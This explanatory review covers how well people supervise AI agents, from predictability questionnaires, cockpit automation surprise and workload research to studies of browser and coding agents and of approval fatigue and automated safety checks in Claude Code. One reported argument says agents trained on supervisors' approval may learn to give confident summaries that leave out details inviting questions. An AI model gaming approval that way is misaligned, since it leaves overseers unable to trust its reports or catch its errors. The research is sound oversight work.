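|---|---|---|
| Effective | The system behaves predictably | 6 |
| Effective | I can tell which responses it will probably give | 6 |
| Epistemic | I have seen enough responses to predict its behaviour | 4 |
| Epistemic | I know from past responses what it will probably do | 6 |
| Aleatory | I can tell the reasons for its decisions | 5 |
| Aleatory | Its behaviour has a consistent pattern | 7 |

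The score is the mean of the six ratings, here 34 ÷ 6, or 5.7. Averaging each pair gives 6 for effective, 5 for epistemic and 6 for aleatory predictability.

Schuff and colleagues started with 60 candidate statements and cut them to 12 with the help of six researchers and 25 online workers. They chose the final six statements after a study of 200 people, each of whom saw one of five versions of an imaginary program that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. The versions differed in how many examples people saw and in how consistently the program classified the same shape. People predicted the class of three shapes, then rated the statements.

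The version a person saw accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The consistent version with plenty of examples scored 2 points higher than the most random one. Doubling the number of examples raised the score by only 0.5 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three facets correlated with one another at 0.88 to 0.90, so a single overall score captures nearly all the information, and small differences between facets mean little.

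### Feelings and forecasts compared

For their second study, Schuff and colleagues recruited another 200 people and used a working program that labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program added up a score for each word, so it handled negation badly, and it also treated "don't" differently from "do not". Participants saw 20 reviews with the program's labels, half of them wrong, and then predicted its labels for 20 more sentences. The program got half of those wrong too, so anyone who gave their own reading of each sentence would have matched the program's label half the time.

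Six groups of 25 saw the program: two with no explanation, two with a heatmap that highlighted the influential words, and two with a bar chart of the same values. One group in each pair could also type in their own sentences. Two more groups saw no explanations and used versions with random noise added to the word scores. Afterwards, everyone filled in questionnaires on felt predictability, trust and other matters.

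The table compares the main results. The sizes of the differences are approximate because they come from the coefficients of the study's statistical models.

| Comparison | Felt predictability | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap instead of bar chart | 0.3 points higher | No clear difference |
| Medium noise instead of none | No clear difference | 15 percentage points fewer |
| High noise instead of none | No clear difference | 17 percentage points fewer |
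| People with more trust in the program | Higher | Fewer |

The correlation between how predictable people felt the agent was and how many forecasts they got right was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. But in a model that adjusted for trust, time spent on the forecasts and several other factors, people who felt the agent was more predictable got moderately more forecasts right.

Trust probably explains much of the discrepancy. People who found the program predictable also tended to trust it (a correlation of 0.56), and people who trusted it more made worse forecasts. Among people with equal trust, those who felt better able to predict the program generally predicted it better. The plain correlation doesn't account for trust, so the worse forecasts of more trusting people could cancel out this relationship.

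With only the felt predictability scores, an evaluator has to rely on the plain correlation and would learn almost nothing about who could predict the program's behaviour. Measuring trust as well might help, but only if the same pattern held for other systems. The study doesn't establish why people who trusted the program more made worse predictions, but a likely reason is that they expected it to label each sentence correctly, and it was wrong half the time.

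Heatmaps scored clearly higher than bar charts for felt predictability, although both presented the same information. This advantage disappeared among people who had tried out sentences of their own. Heatmaps scored only 0.2 points higher than no explanation, which may have been chance. Forecasts were 4 or 5 percentage points better with either kind of explanation than with none. That difference may also have been chance, but the study cannot rule out a small benefit.

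Even so, changing the presentation altered how predictable the program felt without a matching change in people's forecasts. One statement on the scale is about whether people can tell the reasons for the system's decisions. An explanation gives those reasons, so this statement may have contributed to the effect. General goodwill towards the program cannot explain the effect, because people who saw heatmaps trusted the program less than those who saw bar charts.

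The noise result is more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on ratings. Random noise made people's forecasts worse, as expected, since nobody can foresee it. But they did not feel any less able to predict the program, even though two example sentences appeared twice so that people could notice inconsistent labels.

In the study with coloured shapes, by contrast, randomness lowered the scores. Nobody has an opinion about which class a blue circle belongs to, so people had to consider what they had seen. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people who read the reviews had an illusion of explanatory depth, which is the belief that one understands something better than one does. They already knew what "I like it!" means, and it is easy to mistake that for knowledge of the program. The shop's employee is in the same position, because knowing the right price for a pack can feel like knowing what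 the agent will enter.

These were short online sessions with programs that made one decision at a time. An agent plans and acts over many steps, and it may do something nobody thought to ask about. Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that the effect sizes will not carry over unchanged, and they recommend testing the scale with large language models next.

### The older SIPA scale

The nearest existing questionnaire measures Subjective Information Processing Awareness (SIPA), which is people's feeling that they can perceive, understand and predict how a system processes information. SIPA is based on the engineer Mica Endsley's concept of situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and predicting how it will develop. People rate six statements from 1 to 6, with two statements each for perceiving, understanding and predicting.

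Schrills, Sieger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness*, gave the scale to 317 users of Germany's COVID-19 contact-tracing app and 230 users of the music service Spotify. Answers to its six items were highly consistent with one another in both groups. Scores correlated with trust at 0.53 for the contact-tracing app and 0.30 for Spotify.

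The Spotify users also filled in a version in plainer language. Their scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.52, which is low for questionnaires meant to measure the same experience. Schrills and colleagues suspect that the plainer wording, with more statements beginning "I", led people to judge themselves more than the system. Anyone who rewords a scale for office workers would need to test it again.

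In Schuff and colleagues' second study, SIPA correlated with their own scale at 0.86, so the two largely measure the same impression. SIPA had no detectable link with correct forecasts, even in the model where felt predictability had one. The narrower scale is therefore the better choice for studying prediction, though only one experiment shows this advantage. Schrills and colleagues suggest comparing SIPA scores with people's performance to find out when an explanation has given users a false sense of awareness, which doesn't require the impression to be accurate.

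### Automation surprise in the cockpit

Questionnaires like these measure a general impression. Aviation researchers have paid more attention to the moment when an expectation fails. In *Automation surprises*, Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) use the term "automation surprise" for when the automatic flight system takes an action the crew did not expect, or does not take one they did expect.

Many of these surprises begin with a change of mode. An autopilot has different modes for tasks such as climbing, levelling off and holding an altitude, and the same control can have different effects in different modes. Pilots select some modes themselves, but the system also switches modes automatically, for example when the aircraft approaches the altitude the pilot has set. If the only sign is a small change on the display, the pilot may miss it and keep assuming the old mode is active. The aircraft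 may then behave as the pilot expects until the pilot gives an instruction that has a different effect in the new mode, or waits for something that the new mode doesn't do.

The pilot's understanding is therefore wrong for some time before the pilot is surprised. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the GPS switched to dead reckoning soon after departure, and the crew's understanding was wrong for most of the voyage.

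An agent can similarly change how it works without any obvious sign. Suppose the shop's agent loses access to the new price list halfway through the job and continues from a copy it saved last month. It still opens pages and enters plausible prices at the same speed. The employee will be surprised only when they reach a product whose old price they remember.

Researchers disagree about where such surprises come from. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts two accounts. One compares a person's understanding with what that person should have known. In the other, people and machines build understanding together as events unfold. An evaluator using the first account would look for what the employee had misunderstood about the price list. An evaluator using the second would also consider the roles of the log, the price list and the colleague who changed the file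 permissions.

### Three ways to measure surprise

The simplest method is to ask pilots in a questionnaire to describe times when the automation did something they hadn't expected. Their answers can reveal problems that testers didn't think to look for. But pilots may have forgotten some of those times, and an agent's supervisor would also have to decide whether an odd but harmless action was worth mentioning.

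Experimenters can use probe questions to find misunderstandings before they lead to surprises. They pause a simulation, ask which mode the system is in or what it will do next, and compare the answer with the truth. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, combined a study of pilots' experiences in service with an experiment on how well pilots understood and tracked the flight management system, the computer that guides an aircraft along its route. The two methods work well together because pilots' experiences show which situations are worth testing.

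In the shop, an experimenter could pause the agent after page 90 and ask the employee which price list it is using. But the question draws attention to the price list. The employee will probably check the source for the rest of the afternoon, so the later part of the run will no longer represent normal supervision.

The third method is to watch for a reaction. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, studied videos of drivers whose partly automated car was heading for an obstacle. They recorded the first frame in which a driver seemed to recognise something unexpected was happening, for example by changing expression, fixing their gaze or moving their body. They also noted when the driver touched the wheel, steered and braked.

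Drivers showed surprise earlier when the obstacle was a car than when it was a rubbish bag, but they put their hands on the wheel and steered at about the same time in both cases. A supervisor who looks startled by an agent's action may likewise be no quicker to stop it. Surprise would also be harder to detect in someone supervising an agent, because a person scrolling back through a log could be surprised, confused or just being thorough.

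### Drivers who expected the car to act

The videos came from experiments that Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) report in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. The experiments show how a person's expectation can be wrong even when the person is attentive and well informed. The participants were 106 employees of Volvo Cars whose jobs did not involve developing automated driving. On a test track in Sweden, each sat behind the wheel of a car that steered, accelerated and braked by itself while following another car at up to 70 kilometres per hour. They had to supervise the car and could take over at any time by steering or braking.

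After 30 minutes, the car in front suddenly changed lanes to avoid an obstacle, either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag. The driver then had about three seconds to respond. The obstacle had also been briefly visible more than ten seconds earlier, as the cars came through a bend. In the first experiment, the automated car braked by itself. In the other two it did nothing, and drivers had to steer or brake to avoid a collision.

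| Drivers | Preparation and reminders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Brief instructions, no reminders | The car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered |
| 16 | Written manual, reminders to watch the road | 5 crashed |
| 30 | Classroom training, reminders to watch the road | 7 crashed |
| 30 | Classroom training, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 crashed |

The drivers in the first experiment soon stopped supervising. Eleven of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The reminders largely prevented this in the later experiments, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) still crashed. The half-hour classroom training explicitly warned drivers that the car did not detect objects on the road, but neither the training nor the requirement to hold the wheel made a statistically significant difference to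 the number of crashes.

Interviews suggest that the drivers crashed because they expected the car to act. Of those who crashed, 95 per cent said afterwards that they had expected it to, according to Pipkorn and colleagues. One driver had been about to steer round the bag but held back, thinking the car would do it. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who crashed rated their trust that the car would handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle in the same two experiments.

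Half an hour of smooth driving had apparently outweighed what the drivers had learned about the car's limits. Several explained that the car had kept its lane and its distance so well that they felt safe. Their prediction was sound for ordinary driving, but they mistakenly extended it to a situation they had not yet seen the car handle.

Some drivers in the second experiment hit the bag even though the car had already failed once. It had drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the bag. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and five later hit the bag. Victor and colleagues think that one kind of failure may not prepare people for another, or that drivers may have regained their trust in the meantime. Similarly, an employee who has seen the agent get a product description wrong might watch the descriptions more closely and still miss errors in the pack prices.

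Watching the road mattered in the study, but it was not always enough to prevent a crash. In the third experiment, 38 per cent of the drivers who crashed glanced away from the road during the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of the others. In the second experiment, all five drivers who crashed had their eyes on the road throughout those seconds.

The drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle may say they trusted the car in order to explain why they did nothing. They also knew that they were on a test track with a safety driver on board, and some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Victor and colleagues therefore do not claim that the same share of drivers would crash on a public road. The drivers also did not rate the car's predictability before the obstacle appeared, so the study cannot show whether a rating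 would have identified those who were about to crash.

### Felt and tested situation awareness

Situation awareness researchers have long studied the gap between what people think they know and what they actually know. Some methods ask people to rate their own awareness, while others pause the task and test it with probe questions. *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness* (2020), a meta-analysis by Endsley of the company SA Technologies, compared the two kinds of measure across earlier studies and found that they diverge.

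The driving experiments show how this divergence can arise. A driver who could see the bag, the road and the car in front might honestly have reported excellent awareness, but a probe question about whether the car would steer round the bag would have exposed the error. Judging by what they said afterwards, nearly all the drivers who crashed would have answered yes.

Scoring well on a test of situation awareness doesn't guarantee good performance either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and how well people did their task. An employee may know that the agent is about to misprice a pack and still be too slow to stop it. The choice of test also matters, and there is no settled way to choose one. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review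 of earlier reviews, concludes that best practice is hard to establish because so many of those reviews focus on particular tools, fields or properties.

### Asking supervisors for forecasts

A rating scale for agents should therefore include predictions of what the agent will do as well as ratings of how predictable it feels. Before a run, the evaluator could show the employee ten product pages and ask what price the agent will enter on each. The evaluator must ask what the agent will do, including any mistakes, because people easily answer with what it ought to do.

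The test also needs pages that the agent gets wrong. In Schuff and colleagues' study, the program was wrong on half of the test sentences. The evaluator could do the same by using past runs to pick five pages that the agent usually gets right and five that it usually gets wrong. Someone who always expects the agent to give the correct price would then score about 5 out of 10, and a higher score would indicate that the person knows where the agent tends to fail.

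Forecasting takes time. In Schuff and colleagues' study, people who spent longer on their forecasts were right more often, so evaluators should give every supervisor the same amount of time. Asking about packs also draws the employee's attention to them, so to study ordinary supervision, the evaluator could ask for forecasts only after the run, about pages the employee has not opened, or collect them from a separate group.

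The questionnaire remains useful alongside the forecasts because comparing them would reveal two problems. A supervisor who rates the agent 6 for predictability but forecasts no better than chance is likely to check too little, while one who rates it 3 but forecasts well may be making needless checks. Answers to the epistemic items might also show whether the supervisor knows how little of the agent's work they have seen.

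### When nothing surprising happens

Supervisors will often report no surprises, but how much evidence this provides depends on how often the difficult situation arises. Suppose one price update in 50 includes packs, and the employee initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent always gets packs wrong. The employee then supervises 20 updates and sees nothing unexpected.

Even if the agent gets every pack wrong, there is a 67 per cent chance (0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times) that none of the 20 updates included packs. The lack of surprises should therefore lower the employee's estimate only from 50 to 40 per cent. If the employee would notice a wrong price only half the time, the estimate should fall only to 45 per cent. The employee would need to see 149 ordinary updates to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one with packs.

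An evaluator can learn more from one well-chosen test. If the agent updates a page for a pack and someone checks that the price is correct, the agent doesn't get every pack wrong. Detecting an agent that fails only some of the time would take several such tests.

For this reason, a supervisor who reports no surprises should also list the difficult cases that came up. "No surprises in 20 updates" sounds much less reassuring when readers know that none of those updates included packs.

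## Does easy supervision go with catching errors?

Since the 1980s, human-factors researchers have compared workload ratings with measured performance to see whether people do better at work that feels easier. They often do, because people tend to perform worse on a harder task and rate it as harder. But there are well-known exceptions, and several resemble supervising an agent.

### Why effort and performance come apart

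People sometimes do better at the version of a task that they find harder. Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*, give an example from tracking, a laboratory task in which a person steers a cursor to follow a target. In one condition, people did a difficult tracking task. In another, they combined easy tracking with a second easy task. People performed better with the two easy tasks but rated their workload higher.

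The proposed explanation is that the mind has separate resources, such as those for perceiving and for responding. A hard task can exhaust one of them and hurt performance. Two easy tasks that use different resources barely interfere with each other, but the person has to coordinate them and feels that extra work.

A display can have the same effect. In one condition, a predictor gave people more precise information for controlling the cursor, and they tracked better. But they had two things to follow on the screen, so their workload ratings were higher than expected from their performance. A panel listing the price agent's next ten changes might help the shop's employee catch errors while making supervision feel like more work.

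Wickens and Yeh (1988), in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, name three situations in which performance and perceived workload diverge. A task feels worse than the results would suggest when people do better by putting in more effort, or when they have to keep several tasks or parts of a display in mind. When tasks compete for the same mental resource, performance suffers more than perceived effort rises. For example, an employee who writes emails while reading an agent's log needs language for both. The afternoon may feel only slightly busier than usual, even if the employee takes in very little of the log.

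Yeh and Wickens also drew on a theory that people can report only what passes through working memory, so they cannot describe processes that have become automatic. If the theory is right, an employee who approves an agent's requests out of habit will be able to say little about how carefully they reviewed them.

*What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) reviews later research and sorts the results into associations, insensitivities and dissociations. The table gives an example of each.

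| Pattern | Meaning | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Performance gets worse as reported workload rises | Among 101 people who watched for signals in a demanding 36-minute task, those who reported more workload detected fewer (a correlation of −0.31) |
| Insensitivity | One measure varies and the other does not follow | Among 173 people in a tiring driving simulation, workload ratings had no relationship with how steadily they kept their lane (0.00) |
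| Dissociation | The measures move in contradictory directions | People tracked better with two easy tasks than with one hard task, but reported more workload |

### Effort in vigilance tasks

Supervising a reliable agent largely requires vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. Matthews and colleagues compared NASA-TLX workload ratings with ten measures of performance on tasks that demand attention, including three from vigilance tasks. The overall workload score had the expected relationship with only four of the ten.

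In all three vigilance tasks, people who reported more effort detected signals better, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.32. A workload scale, however, counts effort as a burden. In the largest of the three tasks, with 342 people, those who thought they had done badly did worse. Reporting more effort and reporting poor performance both raise the overall workload score, but one went with better detection and the other with worse. They cancelled out, leaving the overall score unrelated to detection (−0.01). An employer who chose the agent with the lowest effort ratings might therefore be choosing the one that supervisors watched least closely.

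People's opinions of their own performance were more informative and related to seven of the ten measures. But even the strongest correlation, 0.50, leaves three-quarters of the variation between people unexplained.

These figures come from comparing different people doing the same task. Matthews and colleagues note that ratings may match performance better when researchers follow the same person across conditions. One supervisor who has used two agents may therefore compare them more usefully than two supervisors who have used one each.

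### Three studies of people checking a browser agent

The most relevant experiments on AI agents are in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the standard interface, which lists the agent's steps alongside summaries and screenshots. Of the finished attempts, person and agent together got 1 of 9 wrong when ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 when collecting tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 when calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but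 none worked out the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Participants found the log long and repetitive, so the second study tested three ways to summarise it. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a short text linked each claim to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

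On average, participants also liked the specification best and the flowchart least of the three, so preference matched error-finding. But each summary was tested on different tasks, and easier tasks could explain the order. The specification was also the slowest to use, taking almost nine minutes per task compared with about six and a half for the others. Participants ranked the original Magentic-UI interface last for overall preference, but those who also ranked the designs by how well each would support checking put it first.

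For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the log. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark each one it had not settled, and a red cross each one it had contradicted. Clicking on a requirement or assumption showed the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four finished answers with the standard interface and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer, could use the web freely, and rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7.

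| Measure | Standard interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when participants found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence in all judgements | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
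| Confidence when participants missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence when participants rightly accepted an answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the scores' standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. It includes a correction because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 1.18 points higher with the new interface, and the standard deviation was about 1.34. Dividing 1.18 by 1.34 gives 0.88, which the correction reduces to 0.85. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

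The new interface therefore seemed to help participants find errors faster without making their judgements more accurate. The percentages correspond to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the standard interface and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra correct judgements came from participants no longer rejecting right answers.

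The change in confidence is more troubling. With the standard interface, participants were much less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer (3.64) than when they rightly accepted one (5.05), so a manager could have had someone else check the answers accepted with low confidence. With the new interface, confidence was about the same in both cases (4.82 and 4.71), so it no longer indicated which accepted answers might be wrong.

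One possible reason is that the green ticks in the checklists could be wrong. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand and followed the agent's own account of what it had done, so participants saw a tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly reported it had met. Similarly, a log for the price agent might show a tick beside "all prices match the new list" while 12 packs were on sale at the price of a single item.

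All these results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. For the time participants took to find errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) includes zero, so the new interface may have saved no time. For confidence after a missed error, the interval only just excludes zero. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats the 11 missed errors with each interface as independent, and some participants must have missed more than one across the study.

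Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not ask participants to rate their workload. Shorter checking times and favourable comments suggest that the new interface was easier to use, but some participants still found it overwhelming. Many participants did the tasks themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the interfaces.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence in a larger experiment. In it, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed its tests. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, either because they made only generic checks or because they misread the evidence of a fault. In earlier interviews, one person recalled that discovering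 an invented article in an AI system's answer "snapped me out of it". Until then, nothing had suggested they needed to look more closely.

### A tool that reduced workload and helped people find bugs

Other evidence suggests that easier supervision and better error-finding can go together. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) measured both workload and success. Its tool presents a coding agent's run as a conversation, with a one-sentence summary of each event and a record of the code changes after each step. Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates examined finished runs, half using the tool and half reading the ordinary logs.

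In two of the tasks, participants had 12 minutes to explain why an agent had failed. Those with ordinary logs found the bug in 2 of 12 attempts, and those with the tool found it in 6 of 10. The researchers excluded one tool user who already knew the agents. Participants who used the tool also reported less workload on every subscale of a shortened NASA-TLX. Across all three tasks, their average frustration was 2.4 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for the others.

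Workload therefore fell and bug-finding improved with the tool, although the evidence is weak. On each bug task, one of six people succeeded with the logs and three of five with the tool. Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant advantage, but if the tool made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in five on each task. The results also compare groups, so they do not show that the people who felt less loaded were the ones who found the bugs.

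In the remaining task, participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about what an agent had done. Those with the tool reported significantly less effort and thought they had done significantly better, but their median score was 67 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for those without it. If Hutter and Pradel had used only this task, their study would look more like evidence that workload can fall without a similar improvement in performance.

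AgentStepper may have helped people with the bugs because it recorded the code itself. In one of the failed runs, the agent tried to change the code and received a message that it had succeeded, but a fault had prevented the change. People using AgentStepper could see that the code was the same as before. The checklist in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, by contrast, repeated the agent's own account, including its mistakes. An interface may therefore both make supervision easier and help people find errors when it shows what happened without relying on the agent's report. For the shop, that would mean displaying each price on the live website beside the price list. Two small studies can only suggest this explanation, and people in the bug tasks already knew that something had gone wrong, which a supervisor usually has to discover first.

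### One dangerous command among routine ones

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people have to answer too many of an agent's permission requests. Software practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on this problem. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

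Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that reviews an agent's actions and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937 (89 per cent), and its success rate did not fall in longer sessions. The published totals can be used to work out how often the testers and the check agreed.

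| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only 6 (5 per cent) of the 116 harmful commands that the check missed. Having them approve every command in addition to the check would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A person who reviews everything by habit is therefore a poor backup for software. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the results, Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval but points out that it still let through 11 per cent of the harmful commands.

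There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers worked in a special environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a careless approval. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the command. If it did not, people who clicked quickly may have been more likely to see it after 50 prompts, and some of the fall would be due to differences between the testers rather than fatigue.

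Anthropic also does not report how often the testers or the check raised false alarms. One customer saw at least one block in about 10 per cent of sessions, but Anthropic does not say how many of those blocks stopped harmless work. Without the testers' false-alarm rate, it is harder to tell why they refused fewer dangerous commands. In the signal-detection terms that Gaube and colleagues use, they may have stopped recognising the dangerous commands, or they may have become reluctant to refuse anything.

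The experimenters did not ask the testers how easy they found the work, so the study cannot show whether their ratings would have matched their performance. It does show that people can answer every request and still catch very little. Replacing the requests with an automated check would probably make supervision feel easier, and in this test the check also stopped more dangerous commands. But that improvement came from the software, and a supervisor's rating would not reveal which commands the check had missed.

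Anthropic's data from real use point in the same direction. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, an AI model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. But flagged sessions are not a random sample, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

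Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence of how much attention they pay, since a careful user would also approve almost everything if almost every command were harmless. Many users also opt out of prompts, which is more revealing. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62 per cent of users have at some point turned them off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

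*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to make a sound decision. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and a user who saw only the name could not have judged the risk by paying more attention. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they do not show how often automatic approval causes harm.

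### Whether agents wear down their supervisors

Approval fatigue might pass after a break, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents also does lasting damage to the abilities that supervision requires.

They argue that a supervisor needs attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, critical judgement and knowledge of the work, and that people keep these abilities by using them. The more an agent does, the less practice its supervisor gets, although the remaining problems are the rare and difficult ones that demand the most skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. An employee who no longer sets prices by hand may eventually forget that packs need their own price, and then fail to recognise the agent's mistake even when looking at it.

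Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that an agent did well. A tired supervisor approves fluent explanations and simple plans without examining them, so training may reward the agent for work that is easy to approve. Future versions could then give more confident summaries and leave out details that would have prompted questions. Supervisors might rate these versions as easier to supervise because they had less to examine.

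The evidence is stronger for some parts of this argument than for others. The planted-command experiment fits the claim that attention declines during a session, and research on automation has long documented complacency. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mainly from other uses of automation and AI, and from people's own reports. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent. They describe the training loop as possible but do not measure it. To show that supervising agents weakens people's ability to find errors, researchers would need to test the same people over months and compare them with a group that did the work by hand.

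They also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to assess, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. Another objection is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but point out that an explanation can be wrong or encourage unwarranted trust, and that no interface can make up for hours of continuous approvals or a supervisor who doesn't know the work.

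A third objection is that better-aligned agents will make vigilant supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has yet demonstrated such agents, and that training on people's preferences cannot produce them if tired supervisors supply the preferences. This reply is strongest where human approval is the main training signal, and weaker where developers can check an agent's results automatically, for instance by comparing every price with a list.

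### Moving attention to plans and results

If people cannot pay close attention to hundreds of requests, they could focus on a few important decisions. They would approve a plan before the agent starts, let it work within fixed limits, and review the results in batches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both limits and batch review, so this proposal addresses their concern. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some agents, including the coding agent Devin, already ask people to approve a plan instead of each step.

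Anthropic's figures give some support to this approach. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests, so they are evidently willing to question plans. But the figure does not show how many faulty plans they catch, because users may also reject a plan when they prefer another one or have changed their minds, and nobody planted errors in the plans to test this.

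The form of the request probably matters too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* points out that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, while the common request to run a single command often shows only one line of code. People might reject dangerous commands more often if the prompt explained their effects. For example, the price agent could ask for permission to "replace the prices on 12 pages for packs of six with the single-item price" instead of showing the code.

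The employee would still not catch the shop's wrong pack prices by approving the plan. They would have to find the errors in the results, ideally by reviewing the pack pages together before customers saw them.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) separates the code an agent produces from the actions it takes along the way, and notes that the effects of those actions may never appear in the code. If the price agent sent the shop's customer list to an outside service while looking for a price, all 200 pages could still be correct. Actions that nobody can undo therefore need a check before they happen. Software can do much of this checking, but Anthropic recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

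Mitchell and colleagues also propose some remedies that would deliberately make supervision harder, such as requiring supervisors to record their own answer before seeing the agent's, or to do the underlying work regularly without help. They cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI. An employee who had to write down the right price for each pack before seeing the agent's would have a good chance of catching all 12 errors, but might well rate that agent lower than one that only asked for approval.

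## How a rating could be tested against oversight success

Most studies so far have measured ratings and error-finding separately, or in groups too small to show how the two relate. In a more decisive study, the same people would supervise several agents and rate each one, and an evaluator would count how many planted faults they caught with each. If people catch more faults with the agents they rate as more controllable and predictable, a short rating could replace the much more expensive fault test.

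### Running the study

Suppose 48 people each supervise three agents that update prices for the shop. Eight people follow each of the six possible orders of agents, so that practice or boredom doesn't favour one agent. With each agent, a supervisor oversees ten updates of 200 pages each, which the agent submits in batches of ten pages. The supervisor either accepts a batch or sends it back and marks the page that looks wrong, which makes 200 decisions per agent.

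The evaluator sets numerical standards beforehand, as a test team does for a landing. The desired result is for the supervisor to send back at least 95 per cent of the faulty batches and no more than 5 per cent of the sound ones. For an adequate result, the limits are 85 and 15 per cent. The supervisor rates the agent from 1 (best) to 10 using a decision tree like the one for the price update.

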